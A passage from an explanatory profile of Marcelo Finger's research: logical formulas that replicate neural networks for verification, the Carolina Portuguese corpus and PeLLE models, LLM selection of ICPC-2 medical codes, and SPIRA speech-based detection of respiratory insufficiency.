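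Each unit then gets its own small set of formulas, and linking formulas make its output equal to the right input in the next layer, so no unit's formulas need to be copied into another's. Preto and Finger build large multiples by repeated doubling, so ten extra letters are enough for a multiple of 1,000. The whole *logical twin*, their name for a set of formulas that computes the same function as a network, grows only polynomially with the length of the network's description.

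They tested the methods on random networks with one output, generating 100 for each width.

| Batch | Hidden layers | Units per layer | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 to 7 | regions, splitting, rescaling |
| 2 | 5 | 1 to 20 | splitting, rescaling |
| 3 and 4 | 10 | 1 to 50 | rescaling |

They measured the time taken to build the formulas and the formulas' total size. In the first batch, splitting was much faster than regions but produced larger formulas, while rescaling was faster than splitting and produced smaller formulas. The gap widened in the second batch. In the last two batches, rescaling took no more than five seconds on average, even for networks with 500 hidden units, and changing the range of the weights made no difference. For the "splitting" program, Preto and Finger adapted Zhang and Bölcskei's idea using side conditions and linking formulas, so the experiments did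 not test the original procedure.

### What a twin is good for

The main use is *verification*, proving that a network has some property for every input. To check whether the small network's output can ever be 0.4 or less, one adds a formula for that condition to the twin and tests whether the whole set is satisfiable. A satisfying valuation would contain an input that produces such an output. None exists here, because the output is 1/2 plus two numbers that are never negative. Whether a network can produce certain outputs is a question of *reachability*. The other property Preto and Finger have expressed this way is *robustness*, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. They encoded both properties in 2023, using earlier, bulkier twins.

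The program built formulas for the 500-unit networks but did not prove anything about them, so they are not evidence that verification works at that size. Preto and Finger describe verification as feasible for some networks, and say that verifying large ones still depended on more compact formulas to represent them. They now have such formulas, but satisfiability in Łukasiewicz logic is NP-complete, so even a short set can take very long to check. A faster but incomplete check might help. Finger and Preto have worked on polynomial-time approximations to Łukasiewicz logic, much as Finger's depth-bounded logics approximate classical logic.

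The theorem guarantees formulas that exactly match a network whose weights are fractions, but the program uses rounded arithmetic and replaces some numbers with nearby fractions. A property that the formulas satisfy only by a very small margin may therefore not hold for the original network.

Preto and Finger acknowledge that a twin is not necessarily easier to understand than the network. It follows the network unit by unit, so someone who can't make sense of the weights is unlikely to do better with the formulas. The region-based method may be more helpful, despite its size, because it gives a simple linear rule for each group of inputs.

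The results also cover only feedforward networks with ReLU hidden units, inputs between 0 and 1, and outputs cut off at 0 and 1. Networks that compute curved functions would need approximate counterparts in logic, and João Lobo, Finger and Preto published a first study of such approximations in 2024.

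## What has he done for Portuguese-language AI, and what is his part in USP's AI center?

Finger's work on language began as an application of logic. In 1997 he, Gabbay, the linguist Ruth Kempson and Rodger Kibble published a prototype parser, a program that works out the structure of a sentence. The parser treated parsing as deduction, with the words as premises and the meaning of the sentence as the conclusion.

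From 2006 to 2010, he and Fábio Kepler used statistics instead. Their taggers label each word's part of speech, which is hard for words like *casa* that can be a noun or a verb. A simple tagger chooses the most probable label given the labels of the previous one or two words. Kepler and Finger used models that vary this number, so the program uses a longer stretch of the sentence only where it helps.

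In 2013 Finger and William Colen Silva published improvements to CoGrOO, a grammar checker for Brazilian Portuguese. Grammar checking also depends on labels. To flag *os menino* ("the boys", without the plural ending on the noun), a program must label *os* as a plural article and *menino* as a singular noun.

In 2019 Finger returned to logic with Felipe Salvatore and Roberto Hirata. Neural networks were scoring well on tests of whether one sentence contradicts another, but they could do so partly by exploiting simple patterns in the wording. The three wrote new tests in which the contradiction depends on logical words such as "and" and "every", or on counting. BERT, an encoder from Google, handled most of these better than older networks but was weaker at counting. What it learned from the English tests also carried over to Portuguese ones.

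### C4AI and the Portuguese group

FAPESP and IBM set up C4AI at USP, and it began work in 2020. Near the end of its first year, the center had 41 research fellows and more than 80 professors, according to a FAPESP report reprinted in Swissnex's *Artificial Intelligence Center completes one year with advances on several fronts*. Fabio Cozman of USP was its director, and Claudio Pinhanez of IBM was his deputy. Seventeen organisations, including Petrobras and Banco do Brasil, had joined a committee to help move its research into industry. In papers from 2024, Finger and his colleagues still credit both FAPESP and IBM with supporting the center.

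Finger leads NLP2 with Sandra Aluísio and Thiago Pardo. C4AI gives the group's goal as open data and tools for advanced processing of written and spoken Portuguese. Three of its projects produce corpora:

- POeTiSA marks the grammatical structure of sentences, so that researchers can build better taggers and parsers.
- TaRSila prepares recordings for speech recognition, speech synthesis and the identification of speakers.
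- Carolina collects general Brazilian Portuguese text.

The group has also worked on applications such as detecting fake news. One of its early products was CORAA, a collection of more than 260 hours of speech from several regions of Brazil. It drew on four existing datasets, which USP students checked.

Another C4AI group, under Pinhanez and Luciana Storto, works on Brazil's Indigenous languages. In related work outside that group's remit, Finger and three colleagues tested ways of measuring a language's complexity in 2024 by how far a computer can compress its texts. Most of the properties they expected held for native South American languages, though the measures were less stable than for Indo-European ones.

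### The Carolina corpus

Many large collections of Portuguese text come from programs that copy whatever web pages they reach. One such program gathered the 2.68 billion tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) of brWaC, a much-used collection from 2017, in 24 hours. This is fast, but nobody chooses the texts, and some public pages cannot be freely redistributed. In OSCAR, another collection, the lines of each text are shuffled to avoid copyright problems, which makes it a poor source for studying how sentences connect.

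Carolina, a collection of Portuguese texts, is a slower project. A team of linguists and computer scientists, including Finger, has been building it since September 2020 (Crespo, Rocha and colleagues, *Carolina*, 2023). They named it after Carolina Michaëlis de Vasconcelos, the first woman to become a professor at a Portuguese university. Most of the texts date from after 1970.

The team first checks what kinds of text a website holds and whether their licences allow redistribution. A program then downloads the texts, keeping them whole wherever possible. The team gives each text a header with whatever it can recover about the text's origin, type and licence. For example, the header for a call for bids from a court's website lists "judicial branch" as its broad type, "request for proposals" as the court's own label, and "judicial" as its social setting.

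If a model picks up a prejudice, researchers can use provenance records to look for the source. They can use text types to train a model for one field, such as law, or to build a balanced sample. Licences set out what users may do with a text.

The first public version had 653 million tokens.

| Broad type | Texts | Tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikis | 603,968 | 237.2 million | 36% |
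| Existing datasets and corpora | 1,098,717 | 214.9 million | 33% |
| Judicial branch | 38,068 | 195.1 million | 30% |
| Legislature, universities, social media and public-domain works | 4,434 | 6.1 million | 1% |

The insistence on open licences largely explains this mixture. Courts and wikis publish a lot of reusable text, but this version contains only 26 public-domain works. Crespo and colleagues planned further surveys to improve the balance. The variety of Portuguese is also uncertain in texts from Wikipedia and Twitter, which do not separate Brazilian writers from others, so the team stores those texts apart from the rest.

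Version 1.2 reached 823 million words in more than 2 million texts, an increase of about a quarter. The FAPESP report that Swissnex reprints gives more than 120 billion words for a C4AI dataset that is evidently Carolina. That would be over 180 times the size of the first public version, so it must be a mistake.

### What the corpus did for language models

*PeLLE* (Mello, Finger and colleagues, 2024) presents three encoders trained on version 1.2 of Carolina to predict hidden words. The team trained pPeLLE from scratch, with a vocabulary drawn from Carolina. For mPeLLE and xPeLLE, they continued training two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on Carolina.

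They compared these with BERTimbau and Albertina, two families of Portuguese models whose main versions were trained on brWaC, a corpus more than three times as large. In one set of tests, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another and how close the two are in meaning. A second set used 7,000 Instagram comments, and a third used decisions of Brazil's federal audit court. The table covers only the smaller versions of each model, and a perfect score is 1.

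| Model | Sentence pairs (average) | Comment offensive or not | Kind of offence | Type of court document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pPeLLE | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| mPeLLE | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| xPeLLE | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| mBERT | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| BERTimbau | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Albertina | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The best evidence for Carolina's value comes from comparing mBERT with mPeLLE, which is mBERT with extra training on the corpus. The training raised the score on court documents from 0.72 to 0.81 and on kinds of offence from 0.39 to 0.49, but the score on sentence pairs fell slightly.

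Mello and colleagues also suggest that a small, well-chosen corpus can produce better models than a large one, since Albertina did no better than PeLLE on several tests. This is harder to accept because the models differ in design as well as data. It is also unclear whether Carolina's many court texts explain pPeLLE's result on court documents, since Albertina did equally well without Carolina. Size still helped a good deal on sentence pairs, where the large version of Albertina averaged 0.89.

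The case for PeLLE therefore rests more on openness than on accuracy, since anyone can download the training texts and repeat the work. Mello and colleagues also say that models trained on open data carry no restrictions from that data, unlike models trained on brWaC, which is for research only. But about two-thirds of the texts in Carolina's first public version have a licence that forbids commercial use. A company could easily select the remaining texts by their headers and train a model on them, but it would have much less data.

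### Choosing medical codes

An encoder such as PeLLE needs further training for each new task. By 2025, general-purpose language models could classify Portuguese text from a written instruction alone. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (Almeida, Camargo et al., 2025) reports a test of 33 such models on the routine primary-care task of assigning each symptom, diagnosis or procedure a code from ICPC-2, an international classification with about 1,300 categories. Vinicius Anjos de Almeida designed the study, ran it and wrote the paper. Finger and the other co-authors reviewed the paper and gave critical feedback.

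The test used 437 phrases people had typed into an ICPC-2 search engine, such as *uso de droga* ("drug use"). For each phrase, a search program found the closest matches among 73,563 expressions with known codes. The language model received between 10 and 200 of these matches and had to choose one code, or leave the answer blank if none was suitable.

| Method | Best F1 score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.874 |
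| o3 | 0.873 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.869 |
| Sabiá-3, from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI | 0.842 |
| Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters | 0.842 |
| First search result, with no language model | 0.804 |

The F1 score penalises both wrong codes and missed ones. Twenty-eight models scored above 0.8, but the last row shows that most of that score came from the search program. Even the best language model added only 0.07. Sabiá-3, whose makers specialise in Portuguese, did no better than Gemma 3, an open general-purpose model small enough to run on a single powerful machine.

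More worrying for clinics, the models usually chose a wrong code when the search had found no suitable one, rather than leaving the answer blank. Some apparent errors, though, came from the answer key. It accepted only one code for *uso de droga*, but the phrase can refer to recreational use or a substance abuse disorder, and DeepSeek-R1 covered both in its written reasoning. Almeida and colleagues suggest using such reasoning to find mistakes in human annotation. Newer models have since replaced the leaders in this ranking, and 437 phrases were too few to cover every code.

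### Detecting breathing trouble from speech

Finger's best-known work on speech is SPIRA, a project that started during the COVID-19 pandemic. It aims to produce a cheap phone app that identifies people with signs of respiratory insufficiency, a failure to get enough oxygen into the blood, and sends them to a doctor. The study that launched the project was *Deep Learning against COVID-19* (Casanova, Gris and colleagues, 2021), with Finger as the last of ten authors.

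The team recorded patients in COVID-19 wards during the first wave in 2020. Everyone read the same sentence, which linguists had written with long but simple words and no obvious place to pause, so that a breathless speaker would probably stop somewhere unnatural. The researchers collected more than 600 patient recordings and kept 566 after discarding those with faults, such as the whispering of the person holding the phone. Healthy volunteers made about 6,000 more recordings through a web app.

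The two groups had recorded in different places, so a neural network could score well by recognising the sound of a hospital ward, without learning anything about breathing. Casanova and colleagues therefore added ward noise to the recordings of both groups. They also cut the recordings into four-second pieces so that the network could not rely on ill people taking longer to finish the sentence. Their network classified 87.0% of the test recordings correctly. Later in 2021, Marcelo Gauy and Finger reached 96.5% on the same test with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, after first training it on a large amount of other Brazilian speech.

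To test whether this would work outside a COVID-19 ward, Gauy, Berti and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminant audio properties in deep learning based respiratory insufficiency detection*, collected new recordings from 26 patients whose respiratory insufficiency had various causes, including asthma and heart disease, and 116 people without it. This time the comparison group also consisted of hospital patients. Models trained on the COVID-19 recordings did much worse than a program that always answered "no insufficiency", which would have been right 82% of the time. The transformer was right 38.8% of the time and the other networks less than 36%.

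The same kinds of network scored above 95% when the researchers trained and tested them on the new recordings. Gauy and colleagues conclude that respiratory insufficiency sounds different depending on its cause, and that a future system might identify the cause. They also mention a simpler explanation. The original models had only compared severely ill people with healthy ones, so other illnesses may have caused errors.

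Gauy, Koza and colleagues (2024) returned to the COVID-19 recordings in *Contrasting Deep Learning Models for Direct Respiratory Insufficiency Detection*, using four networks pretrained on thousands of hours of YouTube audio. The best detected respiratory insufficiency with 99.98% accuracy. But none could estimate patients' blood oxygen levels, even though low oxygen is central to the condition. The correlation between estimated and measured levels never averaged more than about 0.25.

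The networks did little better on an easier version of the task, deciding whether a patient's oxygen saturation was above 92%. They were right about 66% of the time. Each test set had 64 recordings above the threshold and 32 at or below it, so answering "above" every time would have done just as well.

Gauy and colleagues explain that hospital treatment may have raised the patients' oxygen levels while their voices still showed signs of illness. Doctors, too, diagnose respiratory insufficiency from several signs, not just oxygen.

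The recording conditions could also explain the contrast. Detection compares patients in wards with volunteers elsewhere, while the oxygen task compares ward patients with one another. A network that had learned to recognise traces of the place or the equipment would do well at detection and fail at the oxygen task. Adding ward noise reduces this risk but cannot mask every difference between recordings. The newer dataset does not rule out this explanation, because its patients and its comparison group mostly came from different hospitals.

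Even so, there is probably a real signal in the speech. Linguists and other researchers in the project found that patients pause differently and differ in vocal pitch and energy, and a microphone would not change where someone stops for breath. It is still unclear how much of the 99.98% depends on such features. A convincing test would record patients and comparison subjects in the same rooms with the same phones.

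Others at USP have worked on turning the research into usable software. In *SPIRA*, Ferreira, Gomes and colleagues (2025) describe building the system twice to the same overall design and what they learned about collecting data, training models and running them. FAPESP funds a successor project, Spira-BM.

### Explaining the field to the public

In 2021 Finger published an essay on the processing of Brazilian Portuguese in *Estudos Avançados*, a USP journal for a broad academic readership. According to a summary by SPIRA, he reviews the field from its first experiments to the rapid spread of machine learning, and discusses open technical and ethical problems. He argues that language processing deals with what to do and how to do it but cannot explain why language is as it is, for which linguistics is still fundamental. His own projects support this view to some extent, since linguists designed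 SPIRA's test sentence and helped devise Carolina's text types.

He also has a column on Rádio USP, the university's station, called *De olho na IA* ("Keeping an eye on AI"). *A personalidade das LLMs* (Avanza, 2026) presents the episode of 28 August 2026, which is about the personality of large language models. The episode's subtitle describes a move from machine learning to "human training", presumably the stage at which people's judgements shape how a model answers. His newspaper column on the origins of modern computing is part of the series *A beleza da matemática* ("The beauty of mathematics").
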